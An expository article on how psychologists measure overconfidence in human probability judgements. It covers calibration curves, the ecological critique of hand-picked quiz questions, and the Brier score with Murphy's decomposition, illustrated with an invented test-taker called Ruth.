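# Measuring overconfidence in human probability judgement

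## What overconfidence in probability judgement means

Overconfidence in probability judgement is the tendency to give one's answers a higher probability of being correct than the proportion that are correct. Psychologists usually study it by asking volunteers questions with known answers, asking how sure they are of each reply, and comparing their stated confidence with the proportion they got right. Overconfidence matters in practice because forecasts, cost estimates and intelligence assessments often rest on someone's stated probability, and people who act on that probability need to know how far to trust it.

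Suppose Ruth is asked whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, an example from *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000). She picks Finland and says she is 80% sure, but Zambia is larger. Her mistake does not show that 80% was the wrong probability, because she allowed a one in five chance of being wrong. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) argue in *Calibration of Probabilities* that one false proposition does not discredit a probability of 0.7, but that if a judge gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 turn out to be true, something is wrong with the judge's probabilities.

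Ruth's case needs far fewer than 10,000 answers. If she gives ten answers at 80% and gets six right, that proves little, because someone whose answers each had an 80% chance of being right would do that badly or worse about 12% of the time. If she gives a hundred such answers and gets sixty right, that chance falls to about four in a million. Both figures assume that the answers are independent, which matters a great deal.

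### Calibration and discrimination

A subjective probability is the strength of a person's belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1; Ruth's 80% is 0.8. A person is calibrated if, for every value of *p*, a proportion *p* of all the statements to which she gives probability *p* are true over the long run. To check this, an experimenter groups her answers by stated confidence (everything from 60% to 69% in one group, say) and plots the proportion correct in each group against the group's mean confidence. The resulting calibration curve is a diagonal line if she is perfectly calibrated. If she chose the answers herself, points below the diagonal show overconfidence.

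The over/underconfidence score is a cruder summary, calculated as mean stated confidence minus proportion correct. A positive score indicates overconfidence. For Ruth's hundred answers, the score is 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on a 1980–1983 research contract, gives mean confidence of 0.80 with 65% correct as a typical result, a score of +0.15.

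The score can be zero even when someone is badly calibrated, because underconfidence on some questions can cancel out overconfidence on others. For example, someone who says 60% on fifty questions and 100% on fifty others, and gets forty right in each batch, has a mean confidence of 0.80 and a proportion correct of 0.80, so her score is zero. But she was right 80% of the time in both batches, which makes her underconfident when she said 60% and overconfident when she said 100%.

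Good calibration alone does not make probabilities useful. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days in every 100. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but tells people nothing beyond the long-run average. A second forecaster says 90% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 18 of them. On the other 80 days she says 15%, and it rains on 12. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are more useful because they have better discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, or in this case wet days from dry. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) uses the example of a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency to show that calibration is not enough to make forecasts good. Forecasts can also discriminate well without being well calibrated. A forecaster who said 60% before every wet day and 40%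 before every dry one would discriminate perfectly but be far too cautious.

### How researchers ask for a probability

Most studies use one of three response formats, and the meaning of "overconfident" shifts a little with each.

In the half-range task, a person chooses one of two answers and then states their confidence in it, from 50% to 100%. Lichtenstein and colleagues give a much-used example: "Absinthe is (a) a precious stone; (b) a liqueur." The scale starts at 50% because anyone less than 50% sure of one answer should have chosen the other. With five options, it would start at 20%.

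In the full-range task, the experimenter chooses the statement ("Absinthe is a precious stone") and the person gives the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it is true. Overconfidence in this task appears at both ends of the scale. Suppose someone says 90% for twenty statements, of which fifteen are true, and 10% for twenty more, of which five are true. Her average stated probability is 50% and half the statements are true, so the difference between them is zero. But a 10% probability that absinthe is a stone is a 90% probability that it is not, and when the experimenter converts her low answers in this way, she is 90% confident and 75% correct.

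Weather forecasts illustrate why the rewriting matters. In 4,138 precipitation forecasts that Root collected in 1962, the low probabilities were too low and the high ones too high, so the forecasts were overconfident both when rain was likely and when it was unlikely. Williams studied eight forecasters in Salt Lake City in 1951 and found that their probabilities of precipitation were too high across most of the scale, which is a bias towards predicting rain. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this is because the public minds carrying an umbrella unnecessarily less than getting soaked.

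In the third format, people give an interval estimate, a low and a high value meant to contain the true quantity with a stated probability. For example, they might be asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. Over many such questions, 90% of a person's intervals should contain the true value. *Overconfidence in probability distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues) reports that 90% intervals contain it as little as half the time. This format differs from the full-range task partly in wording, since any question about the population of Brazil can be rephrased to ask whether Brazil has more than 85 million people.

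### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Outside these tasks, people also use "overconfidence" in other senses. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence in the research, and Ruth can show any one of them without the other two.

A student takes a ten-question quiz, gets three right and believes she got five. This is overestimation, which means thinking one performed better than one did. Her classmates also averaged three, and she believes they averaged five, so she does not think she did better than they did. She is also unsure of her own score, giving a 90% range of two to eight.

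The following week's quiz is easy. Ruth scores eight and estimates her score as eight, with a suitably wide range around it. The class also averaged eight, but she thinks it averaged six. This is overplacement, because she thinks she is better relative to others than she is.

Overprecision, being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, takes longer to detect. Suppose that over twenty quizzes Ruth's guesses at her own score are too high as often as too low, and that she correctly judges her rank in the class. For each quiz she also gives a range that she is 90% sure contains her score. About eighteen of the ranges should contain it, but only ten do. Ruth does not overestimate her ability, but she does overestimate how precisely she knows it.

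Overprecision is the form of overconfidence that concerns probability judgement itself, because it compares how sure people say they are with how accurate they are. Overestimation is also involved when the performance being judged is a single answer. If Ruth is too sure that she got the absinthe question right, she overestimates her performance on that item and is also too sure of a belief, and no analysis of her reply can separate the two. She cannot be too sure that she got it *wrong*, because if she were convinced that "precious stone" was the wrong choice, she would be convinced that "liqueur" was right and would have chosen it.

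Moore and Healy consider this confounding the field's leading problem. They estimate that 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation and that about 74% of those asked for confidence item by item, so nearly half of the empirical literature used a task that cannot distinguish the two forms. Another 31% examined overprecision directly, and 5% examined overplacement. A finding about how people rank themselves as drivers is therefore poor evidence about whether they are right 90% of the time when they say they are 90% confident.

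### In what sense can a personal probability be wrong?

One philosophical objection to measuring overconfidence comes from the subjectivist view, championed by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, that a probability is only a degree of belief. On this view, there is no correct probability of rain tomorrow for a forecaster to miss. Subjectivists do require coherence, meaning that a person's probabilities must obey the laws of probability (the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, for instance), but Ruth can meet that requirement and still be 80% sure of Finland.

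Calibration seems to avoid the difficulty because it compares a set of beliefs with a set of facts. A coherent person must expect, on average, that 80% of the answers to which she assigns a probability of 80% are true, because the expected proportion equals the average of her probabilities. It does not follow that she should be confident the actual proportion will be near 80%.

*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems about when a coherent person expects to be calibrated. If she learns the outcome of every earlier event before judging the next, she always expects to be calibrated. Without such feedback, she expects to be calibrated on an exchangeable set of events (one in which the order makes no difference to her probabilities) if and only if she views the events as independent.

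*Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) illustrates both conditions with a coin example. An urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. One coin is drawn and tossed ten times. Before the first toss, the right probability of heads on each toss is 60%, but the coin will land heads either ten times or never, so a sensible person who assigns 60% to each toss knows in advance that she will be miscalibrated. The tosses are exchangeable but far from independent. If she instead sees the result of each toss before judging the next, she knows after one toss which kind of coin it is, assigns 100% or 0% from then on, and is right every time.

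Dawid proved a general theorem for the case with feedback. Each day a coherent forecaster gives a probability to some event of the following day. Suppose we select days by any rule that uses only what he knew before each outcome, and let *π* be his average forecast on those days and *p* the proportion of the events that occurred. He must then assign probability 1 to *p* − *π* shrinking to zero as the number of selected days grows. Dawid found this embarrassing for the theory of coherence, because a coherent forecaster must rule out lasting miscalibration whatever his record, and no realistic forecaster is that confident.

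Quiz-takers in a laboratory normally get no answers until the end. Ruth's hundred questions are unrelated, but her chances of getting them right may not be independent, because she is answering all of them. If she suspects that she tends to feel too sure, then learning that forty of her 80% answers were wrong would lower her confidence in the next one, so she can't treat being right on one question as independent of being right on another. *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* (1977) concludes more generally that a person unsure of her own calibration will never see any two events as independent. Ruth may therefore be coherent and still come out of the test miscalibrated.

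Kadane and Lichtenstein noted that no earlier study had tested the independence condition, but they did not think this invalidated the findings of pervasive overconfidence. That seems reasonable, because although dependence explains why one person's results might differ greatly from her stated probabilities, it does not by itself explain why many people answering different sets of questions would err in the same direction, unless the questions mislead them all in the same way.

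It also remains unclear whether the numbers people give in these tests are probabilities in the subjectivist sense. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, show that no single rule of the form "when she says X%, read Y%" can turn one coherent set of probabilities into a different one. Suppose ten outcomes are equally likely and exactly one must happen, so each has a probability of 10%. A rule that reads every 10% as 5% would make them add up to 50%. If such a rule improves all of someone's answers, those answers were not coherent probabilities, only numbers on a scale that resembles probability. Kadane and Fischhoff add that calibration studies rarely check for coherence.

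Dorst places the main disagreement in the step from "miscalibrated" to "irrational". A pupil whose teacher gave her an outdated geography textbook will be confident and often wrong, but not because of faulty reasoning. Tests compare people's confidence with the proportion of their answers that are true. Showing that people are irrational would require comparing their confidence with the confidence their evidence warranted, which nobody has measured. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whom Dorst quotes, took the opposite view in a dispute with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, writing that "subjective probability judgments should be calibrated". A psychologist who wants to call the gap between confidence and accuracy a bias has to settle this dispute first. Someone who must act on another person's 80% does not, because if only 60% of such judgements are true, the consequences are the same whatever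 caused the gap.

In a 1991 review of the field, the psychologist Gideon Keren complained that calibration researchers had repeatedly measured how well confidence matched accuracy without an adequate theory of how people arrive at their confidence. The leading research group had already conceded something similar. Perceptronics describes that group's own standard review as "stronger on statistical theory than on psychological theory".

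### A short history

Meteorologists were the first to compare stated confidence with outcomes. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, gave each of 1,951 weather predictions a weight for how confident he was, then counted how many came true. He was right on 98.5% of the predictions he had marked "almost certain", 93.8% of the normal ones and 78.7% of the doubtful ones. Laboratory work began in the late 1950s with Joe and Pauline Adams, who called calibration "realism of confidence".

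Stuart Oskamp extended the question to clinical judgement. In 1962 he had psychology students, trainees and experienced clinicians judge from 200 men's personality-test profiles whether each man was a psychiatric or a medical patient. The students were 78% confident and 70% correct. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes his better-known 1965 study, in which 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists, read the case of "Joseph Kidd" in four instalments and answered the same five-option questions after each. Their mean confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while their accuracy stayed below 30%. In the late 1960s Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa found that students' interval estimates were much too narrow.

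In the 1970s these scattered studies grew into a research programme centred on the Oregon Research Institute, where Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff worked with military research funding. When Lichtenstein and colleagues surveyed the field in 1976, they found that none of the later researchers had cited the Adamses or Oskamp. They also found much the same overconfidence on two-choice questions among American armed forces personnel, employees of their own institute and British undergraduates. Weather forecasters did much better. In one large set of official forecasts for the period immediately ahead, stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.03 on average. In the early 1980s, experimenters gave longer instructions, had people sort the questions by how much they knew, and asked about future events instead of known facts, but Perceptronics reported that the overconfidence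 hardly changed.

In the early 1990s critics challenged the finding on two grounds. Gigerenzer, Peter Juslin and others argued that experimenters had picked unusually tricky questions, and that overconfidence would shrink or vanish with questions drawn at random from a defined population. Dale Griffin and Tversky replied that randomly drawn questions were too easy to reveal the bias. Their argument rests on the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. The second criticism came from Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu, who showed in 1994 that random error in people's responses can produce apparent overconfidence through regression to the mean, even when the underlying judgements are sound.

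Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, objected that researchers who called overconfidence a regression artefact seemed to mean something different by "overconfidence" from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. He also judged that no single theory yet accounted for the facts. Juslin and colleagues, who had taken part in the dispute, pooled the two-choice studies in 2000 and concluded that there was very little evidence of a bias in how people process information. They also found that randomly drawn and hand-picked questions gave different results even after allowing for difficulty.

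## Choosing the questions

The choice of questions in a confidence test can by itself make Ruth look overconfident. If the tester picks questions that she tends to get wrong but feels just as sure about, her over/underconfidence score goes up, even if she is generally a good judge of what she knows.

The theories behind Gigerenzer's and Juslin's criticism of the usual quizzes are called ecological models because they explain confidence by how well a person's knowledge fits the environment in which she acquired it. The argument depends on the distinction between representative and selected item samples. A representative item sample consists of questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all pairs of large German cities. In a selected item sample, the experimenter picked the questions or did not describe where they came from.

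### How sensible confidence can come out too high

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) gave the best-known version of the argument in *Probabilistic Mental Models*. Suppose someone asks a West German student of the time whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. She first tries to remember the populations. If she recalls that Bonn has more than 290,000 people and Heidelberg fewer than 200,000, she answers "Bonn" and says she is 100% sure.

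Usually she can't remember, so she looks for a cue, which is another fact about the two cities that tends to go with size. One cue is whether a city has a team in the Bundesliga, the top German football division. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had one, so she tries other cues until one separates the two cities. Bonn was the capital, so she chooses Bonn. Her confidence equals the cue's validity, which is how often it points to the larger city when it separates a pair. If no cue separates the two cities, she guesses and says 50%.

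Gigerenzer and colleagues took every pair of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in which only one had a Bundesliga team, and found that the city with the team was larger in 91% of the pairs. Suppose Ruth knows nothing about German cities except this football cue, and has learned from experience how often it is right. A tester draws 100 of these pairs at random. Ruth picks the city with the team each time, gives her confidence as 91%, and gets about 91 right, so her score is about zero.

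A second tester wants a more interesting quiz. He drops many of the pairs that anyone could guess and looks for small towns with famous teams, until 35 of his 100 questions are exceptions to the rule. Ruth applies the same cue and again says 91%, but she now gets only 65 right. Her score is 0.91 − 0.65 = +0.26, although she knows as much as before. If a third tester left out every exception, Ruth would get all 100 right and be underconfident by 0.09. With a cue this good, a tester can raise the score much more than lower it.

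People who write quizzes have good reason to behave like the second tester. A general-knowledge test is likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, and almost everyone wrongly picks New York. Quiz writers rarely ask about Berlin and Rome, which most people would get right. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) give an American example. Atlanta has one of the world's fifty busiest airports and Baltimore does not, which suggests that Atlanta is the larger city, but Baltimore had more people. A tester who prefers pairs like this one will find overconfidence in people whose cues work well on other questions.

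The argument assumes that people have learned roughly how reliable their cues are. Gigerenzer and colleagues called this a bold assumption and supported it with research suggesting that people register with little effort how often things occur. Random sampling can test the assumption. If Ruth believed that the football cue worked 99% of the time, she would be overconfident on randomly drawn pairs too.

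### The experiments with German cities

In 1991 Gigerenzer and colleagues knew of no study of confidence in general knowledge that had defined a population of questions and sampled from it, so they ran one. They listed the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random and formed all 300 possible pairs. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz said which city in each pair was larger and how confident they were, on a scale from 50% to 100%. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. A second experiment, with 97 new students, used the 210 pairs from a fresh draw of 21 cities.

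| Questions | Mean confidence | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, general knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | +0.138 |
| First experiment, random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.009 |
| Second experiment, general knowledge | 71.6% | 56.2% | +0.154 |
| Second experiment, random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | +0.028 |

The students' confidence was 4 points lower on the general-knowledge questions in the first experiment and 6.5 points lower in the second, whereas the simplest version of the theory predicts no change. This suggests they had some sense that these questions were harder. But their accuracy was 19 points lower both times, and nearly all the overconfidence comes from that difference.

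Calibration on the city pairs was not perfect either. When students in the first experiment said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right 90.8% of the time on the cities and 72.4% of the time on the general-knowledge questions. On the cities, underconfidence at the low end of the scale offset this overconfidence. In the second experiment, 60 of the 97 students were overconfident on the cities, and 92 were overconfident on the general-knowledge questions. Sixty is more than we would expect if students were equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident, but they all answered questions about the same 21 cities, and with a different sample of cities most of them might have been underconfident.

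Other remedies had much less effect. Gigerenzer and colleagues warned half the students in the first experiment that people tend to overestimate their knowledge, and offered half of each group a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of French champagne for the best performance. The warning made no detectable difference to confidence, and the prize, if anything, raised it.

City questions differ from general-knowledge questions both in content and in how the experimenters chose them. To separate the two, the researchers picked 50 of the 300 city pairs to match the general-knowledge questions in difficulty, item by item. The students were just as overconfident on these 50 as on the general-knowledge questions. So the subject of cities does not prevent overconfidence, and picking the hard items from a set that shows no overconfidence is enough to produce it. The result does not show whether trickiness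 or plain difficulty is responsible, because the 50 pairs had both.

Juslin's group independently reached the same conclusion. His 1994 paper, which in its title attributes overconfidence to "informal experimenter-guided selection of almanac items", reported almost no overconfidence with randomly drawn questions. Juslin and colleagues put accuracy in these first studies, his and the German one, at between 70% and 80%. Juslin also sampled questions at random from several subjects, which is a broader basis for a claim about general knowledge than one well-known set of German cities.

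### Did the students know the quiz was tricky?

The students in Konstanz also estimated how many answers they had got right in each block of 50. In the first experiment, their estimates for the general-knowledge questions were only about one too low, although their confidence in the individual answers was far too high. For the city pairs, their estimates were about nine too low.

Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this with a story about two wine tasters. One offers the other a bottle from his cellar if he can guess where the grapes grew, and sometimes picks an untypical wine to test him. The friend tastes a wine and is fairly sure it is Portuguese, because wines like it usually are. But he knows that his host sometimes picks untypical wines, so over many evenings he expects to be right less often than his confidence in each guess would suggest. On this account, the students used their knowledge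 of cities or history to judge each answer, but relied on their knowledge of quizzes to estimate how many they had got right.

A critic can use this result against the theory. In the second experiment, the students who made a single estimate of their score on all 50 general-knowledge questions put it at 52% on average, but their mean confidence in the separate answers was 71%. Their actual score was 57%. If their beliefs had been coherent, their estimated score would have matched their mean confidence. The experimenters had even told them that X% of the answers they marked X% should be right. The students seem to have known that quizzes are tricky but ignored this when they rated each answer, which looks like a mistake, though a different one from overrating what one knows.

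*Probabilistic Mental Models* replies that a probability for a single answer differs from a frequency over many answers, and that on some views of probability the two can't be meaningfully compared. This defence concedes a lot, because people who ask how confident someone is and are told 71% usually want to know how often such answers are right. They will be misled if the number leaves out something the person knows.

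### Were the random questions just easier?

Griffin and Tversky's objection that randomly drawn questions are easier fits the German result, since the students got 72% of the city pairs right and only 53% of the general-knowledge questions. In Griffin and Tversky's own study, reported in 1992, participants judged which of two American states had the larger population, the higher voting rate or the higher level of education. They were right 68%, 51% and 49% of the time, respectively. Their mean confidence was higher than their accuracy, so overconfidence seemed to return once the questions were hard enough.

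Juslin and colleagues objected that accuracy on two of the three topics was no better than chance. On a scale that starts at 50%, a group that gets 49% right will have a positive overconfidence score even if every member says 50% to every question. They argued that, by the same reasoning, a study could appear to show that people are underconfident by asking only questions that nearly everyone gets right.

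A defender of Griffin and Tversky might answer, with some reason, that the state data still count as evidence of overconfidence. Someone who knows nothing useful about voting rates should say 50% every time. If she says more, she is trusting cues that don't work, which is a mistake even when the questions are sampled at random. Defenders of the ecological theory can reply that it predicts good calibration only in familiar subjects, where people have had the chance to learn which cues to trust, and few people have had much practice at comparing states by turnout. But they would have to say beforehand which subjects count as familiar, because otherwise they could explain away any overconfident result by calling the subject unfamiliar.

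By 1998 there were enough studies for Juslin and colleagues to compare the two kinds of question set on a larger scale. They collected results from half-range general-knowledge tests, each from different participants, with 95 from selected samples of questions and 35 from representative ones. Mean confidence was 0.73 in both groups. The proportion correct was 0.64 for selected samples and 0.72 for representative ones, so the overconfidence scores were +0.09 and +0.01, each with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.02. The average size of the score, ignoring its sign, was 0.10 for selected samples and 0.03 for representative ones, so the low score for representative samples was not caused by large errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

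The ecological models predict this pattern, but it does not answer Griffin and Tversky's objection, since the selected questions were still harder. So the reviewers took the 12 representative samples with less than 70% correct and compared them with the 29 selected samples whose proportions correct matched theirs to two decimal places. Both groups averaged 65% correct. The selected samples had a mean score of +0.10 and the representative ones +0.05, again with intervals of ±0.02.

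Accuracy was equal, so the difference must lie in confidence, which works out at about 75% on the selected questions and 70% on the random ones. That makes sense if questions can be hard in two ways. People lose confidence when they know little about a subject and have weak cues or none, but they stay confident when a question has a misleading cue, because the cue seems as good as usual.

Ronis and Yates's 1987 study of basketball forecasts provides similar evidence. Researchers can't choose upcoming games for their surprising results, as they can with general-knowledge questions. Participants got fewer game predictions right than general-knowledge questions, yet they were more overconfident about the general knowledge, the opposite of what we would expect from difficulty alone. Predicting a game also differs from recalling a fact in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect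 of how questions are chosen.

Matching leaves the +0.05 on hard random questions unexplained. It may reflect a real tendency to be overconfident when one knows little, or the statistical effects that make hard sets look overconfident in general. Matching also does not show what the selected samples had in common. Juslin and colleagues counted a set as representative only if the study explicitly reported that the experimenters had defined a population and drawn from it at random, so the "selected" group includes every study that did not report this. Some of those sets may have been full of misleading questions and others practically random. This probably makes the measured difference too small, and it means that nobody can tell how misleading a set must be to produce a score of +0.10. The studies also differed in many other ways. For example, Swedish participants were more common in the representative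 group, though the difference between the two kinds of sample appeared among both Swedes and non-Swedes.

### Random, but from which population?

Researchers who draw questions at random must still choose the set to draw from, and that choice can change the score. In *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design*, Hoffrage and Hertwig describe a test in which Austrian students compared the populations of American cities. Ten students saw random pairs from the 72 cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants. Their mean confidence was 70.7% and they got 72.3% right, a score of −0.016. Another ten saw random pairs from the 32 cities with more than 400,000 inhabitants. Their mean confidence was 73.6% and they got 61.5% right, a score of +0.121.

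Each set was representative of its own population, but the two led to opposite conclusions about whether the students were overconfident. The groups were small, but the reason for the difference is clear. An Austrian who has heard of only one of two American cities can sensibly guess that it is the larger. That cue was right 77.4% of the time among cities over 200,000 but only 69.3% among those over 400,000. Restricting the quiz to big, famous cities made the students feel more knowledgeable but made their main cue less reliable. The accuracy of the football cue also falls, from about 90% among German cities over 100,000 to 65% among those over 300,000.

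Hoffrage and Hertwig, one of whom helped design the original German experiments, admit that they cannot say in general which population is the right one to sample from. This weakens the claim that representative questions show how well calibrated people "really" are. The 100,000 cut-off in the Konstanz experiments was a round number, and a different cut-off might have changed the result.

### Putting a question set together

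A tester can still do much better than picking questions from an almanac. The tester should first choose a population that leaves little room for choice about what to include. Hoffrage and Hertwig suggest small, complete sets such as all African states. The 54 African members of the United Nations make 1,431 pairs, with no need for a cut-off. Where a cut-off is unavoidable, the tester should fix it before seeing any answers, and could repeat the test with a second cut-off to see whether the score changes.

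Next, a computer or a table of random numbers should draw the questions. Drawing each pair separately makes the results depend less on any one item than drawing a set of items and pairing each with every other. In the first Konstanz experiment, which paired every city with every other, each city appeared in 24 of the 300 questions, so one city that everybody misjudged could spoil the answers to all 24.

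The test should also cover several topics. Griffin and Tversky's participants were right 68% of the time about state populations and 49% of the time about education, so a study of either topic alone would have misrepresented how much they knew about states. People tend to use the same few cues throughout a topic, and if one of those cues is bad, asking more questions of the same kind will repeat the error.

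A small pilot can then show how hard each topic is. If people get about half the answers right, the topic can hardly show underconfidence, and if they get nearly all right, it can hardly show overconfidence. Some topics on which people get more than 75% right are worth including, because overconfidence is most informative there. Juslin and colleagues found no study with representative questions and more than 75% correct answers that showed statistically significant overconfidence.

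The tester should use the pilot to choose topics, not individual questions. Dropping questions because nearly everybody gets them right, or because nearly everybody gets them wrong and they look like mistakes, turns a random sample back into a selected one, as the 50 hard city pairs from Konstanz show. The tester should drop a question only if it is ambiguous or its official answer is wrong or out of date, and should judge this without looking at how people answered.

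Finally, the write-up should state the population, the source and date of the list, how the draw worked, and which questions the tester removed and why. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a score of +0.10 reflects people's overconfidence or the choice of questions.

### When a hard set is the right test

Hard questions can still be legitimate, because sometimes the cases that matter are hard. A hospital consultant may see only patients whom other doctors could not diagnose. A test of her confidence should draw at random from those patients, even if she misdiagnoses most of them. The sample would represent her work, so overconfidence on it would be a practical problem whatever its cause.

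A deliberately tricky set is also appropriate when someone chooses the cases a person will face in real life. Forgers try to produce paintings that have all the usual signs of being genuine, so a dealer who is well calibrated on ordinary paintings may still be far too sure that a fake is genuine. Testing her on good forgeries would show whether she lowers her confidence when she has reason to suspect a trap. The host who brings up odd bottles from his cellar is testing his friend in the same way, and Gigerenzer and colleagues considered this a reasonable way to find out someone's limits. But the friend's score on those bottles doesn't show how far to trust him about wine in general.

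## Scoring confidence in two-choice answers

Ruth has now answered 200 two-choice questions and stated her confidence in each answer on the half-range scale, from 50% to 100%. She used only four confidence levels. The tester marks her answers and sorts them by level.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Proportion correct | Confidence minus proportion correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
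| 70% | 60 | 39 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 100% | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| All (mean 78%) | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | +0.08 |

Ruth's calibration curve plots the proportion of correct answers against her stated confidence. It starts just above the diagonal, crosses it between 50% and 70%, and ends well below it. She does slightly better than chance when she thinks she is guessing, and is wrong too often when she feels sure. The tester should print the number of answers beside each point, because a point based on four answers looks the same as one based on sixty.

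Ruth's accuracy rises by 30 percentage points as her confidence rises by 50, so her confidence carries some information. Confidence isn't always informative. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people whether European or Asian children had drawn small sketches, and whether stocks would go up or down after the period shown on a chart. People got 53% of the sketches and 47% of the stocks right, and the researchers found no sign of calibration on either task.

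The over/underconfidence score uses only the bottom row of the table. Mean confidence is (40 × 0.50 + 60 × 0.70 + 60 × 0.90 + 40 × 1.00) / 200 = 156/200 = 0.78. The proportion correct is 140/200 = 0.70, so the score is 0.78 − 0.70 = +0.08.

Ruth is an invented example, but her results are like those of real people. In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981) gave 200 general-knowledge questions to 71 people. The men were 76% confident and 66% correct, and the women were 72% confident and 62% correct, so both groups scored +0.10. All but five of the 71 people were overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also report that when people are 90% confident in their answers, they are typically 75% correct, as Ruth was.

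### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the most widely used overall measure in 1950. It charges each answer the squared distance between the stated probability, *f*, and the outcome, *d*, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*f* − *d*)²

When Ruth says 90% and is right, her penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. When she says 90% and is wrong, it is 0.9² = 0.81. Her penalties total 10 for answers at 50%, 13.8 for those at 70%, 12.6 for those at 90%, and 6 for those at 100%, where she was wrong six times with a penalty of 1 each. Dividing the sum of 42.4 by her 200 answers gives a Brier score of 0.212, where a lower score is better.

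Squaring the distance gives people a reason to state what they believe. If Ruth thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right, her expected penalty for saying *f* is 0.7(1 − *f*)² + 0.3*f*². This is lowest when she says 70%, at 0.21, and rises to 0.30 if she says 100%. If the penalty were the plain distance instead, she would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do best to claim to be certain. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if honest reporting gives the best expected result.

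Ruth's score of 0.212 is better than the 0.25 that anyone would get by saying 50% to every question, whatever they know. But she would have scored 0.21 if she had given the same answers and said 70% every time, so varying her confidence from question to question made her score slightly worse.

### Murphy's decomposition

Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, published a formula in 1973 that helps to explain this result. Group the answers by stated confidence. Let *n* be the number of answers in a group, *f* the confidence stated for them and *c* the proportion correct in that group, and let *C* be the proportion correct overall. Then:

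Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*f* − *c*)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*c* − *C*)² + *C*(1 − *C*)

The three terms are calibration, resolution and uncertainty.

The calibration index is the average squared gap between the curve and the diagonal, with each group weighted by its size. For Ruth it is (40 × 0.05² + 60 × 0.05² + 60 × 0.15² + 40 × 0.15²) / 200 = 2.5/200 = 0.0125. The square root of 0.0125 is about 0.11, so her typical gap is around 11 percentage points. A perfect index is zero, but chance alone keeps almost everyone above that. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff called people "pretty well calibrated" if their index was below 0.010, and only six of their 71 participants were. The average was 0.031, and the worst index they had ever seen over 200 questions was 0.115.

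Resolution measures discrimination. It is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and overall accuracy. Ruth's resolution is (40 × 0.15² + 60 × 0.05² + 60 × 0.05² + 40 × 0.15²) / 200 = 2.1/200 = 0.0105. Higher resolution is better, so the formula subtracts it.

Uncertainty is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, so Ruth's Brier score is 0.0125 − 0.0105 + 0.21 = 0.212, as before. She did slightly worse than a constant 70% because her miscalibration added 0.0125 to her score, while her discrimination subtracted only 0.0105. If she had assigned 55%, 65%, 75% and 85% to the same four groups of answers, her calibration index would have been zero and her Brier score 0.1995.

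The uncertainty term means something different in a quiz than in forecasting. A weather forecaster has no influence over how often it rains. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, gives the example of two diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23. Only 10% of the first diagnostician's patients had the disease, against 45% of the second's. Subtracting uncertainty leaves 0.04 for the first and −0.0175 for the second, so the second showed more skill despite a worse Brier score.

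In a half-range quiz, however, the same term depends on how many answers the person got right, and Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest calling it "knowledge". If Ruth had got 90% right, the term would have been 0.09 instead of 0.21, and her Brier score would probably have been much lower even if she had judged her own answers no better. The Brier score therefore mixes how much people know with how well they judge their own answers. A tester who cares only about that judgement should report the calibration index and the resolution separately.

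The highest achievable resolution is also lower in a quiz. In theory, Ruth's could reach 0.21 if the answers at each level of confidence were either all right or all wrong. Yates finds it hard to imagine how anyone could do this without knowing the correct answers, and someone who knew that her choice was wrong would have chosen the other answer. A well-calibrated person with 140 correct answers would do best if she were certain of 80 answers, all of them right, and gave 50% to the other 120, of which 60 were right. Her resolution would be 0.06, about six times Ruth's.

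### Good numbers for bad reasons

Errors that cancel out in the over/underconfidence score still raise the calibration index. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff invented a test-taker, Baruch, to explain calibration to their participants. His over/underconfidence score is zero, but his calibration index is 0.018, which is worse than Ruth's.

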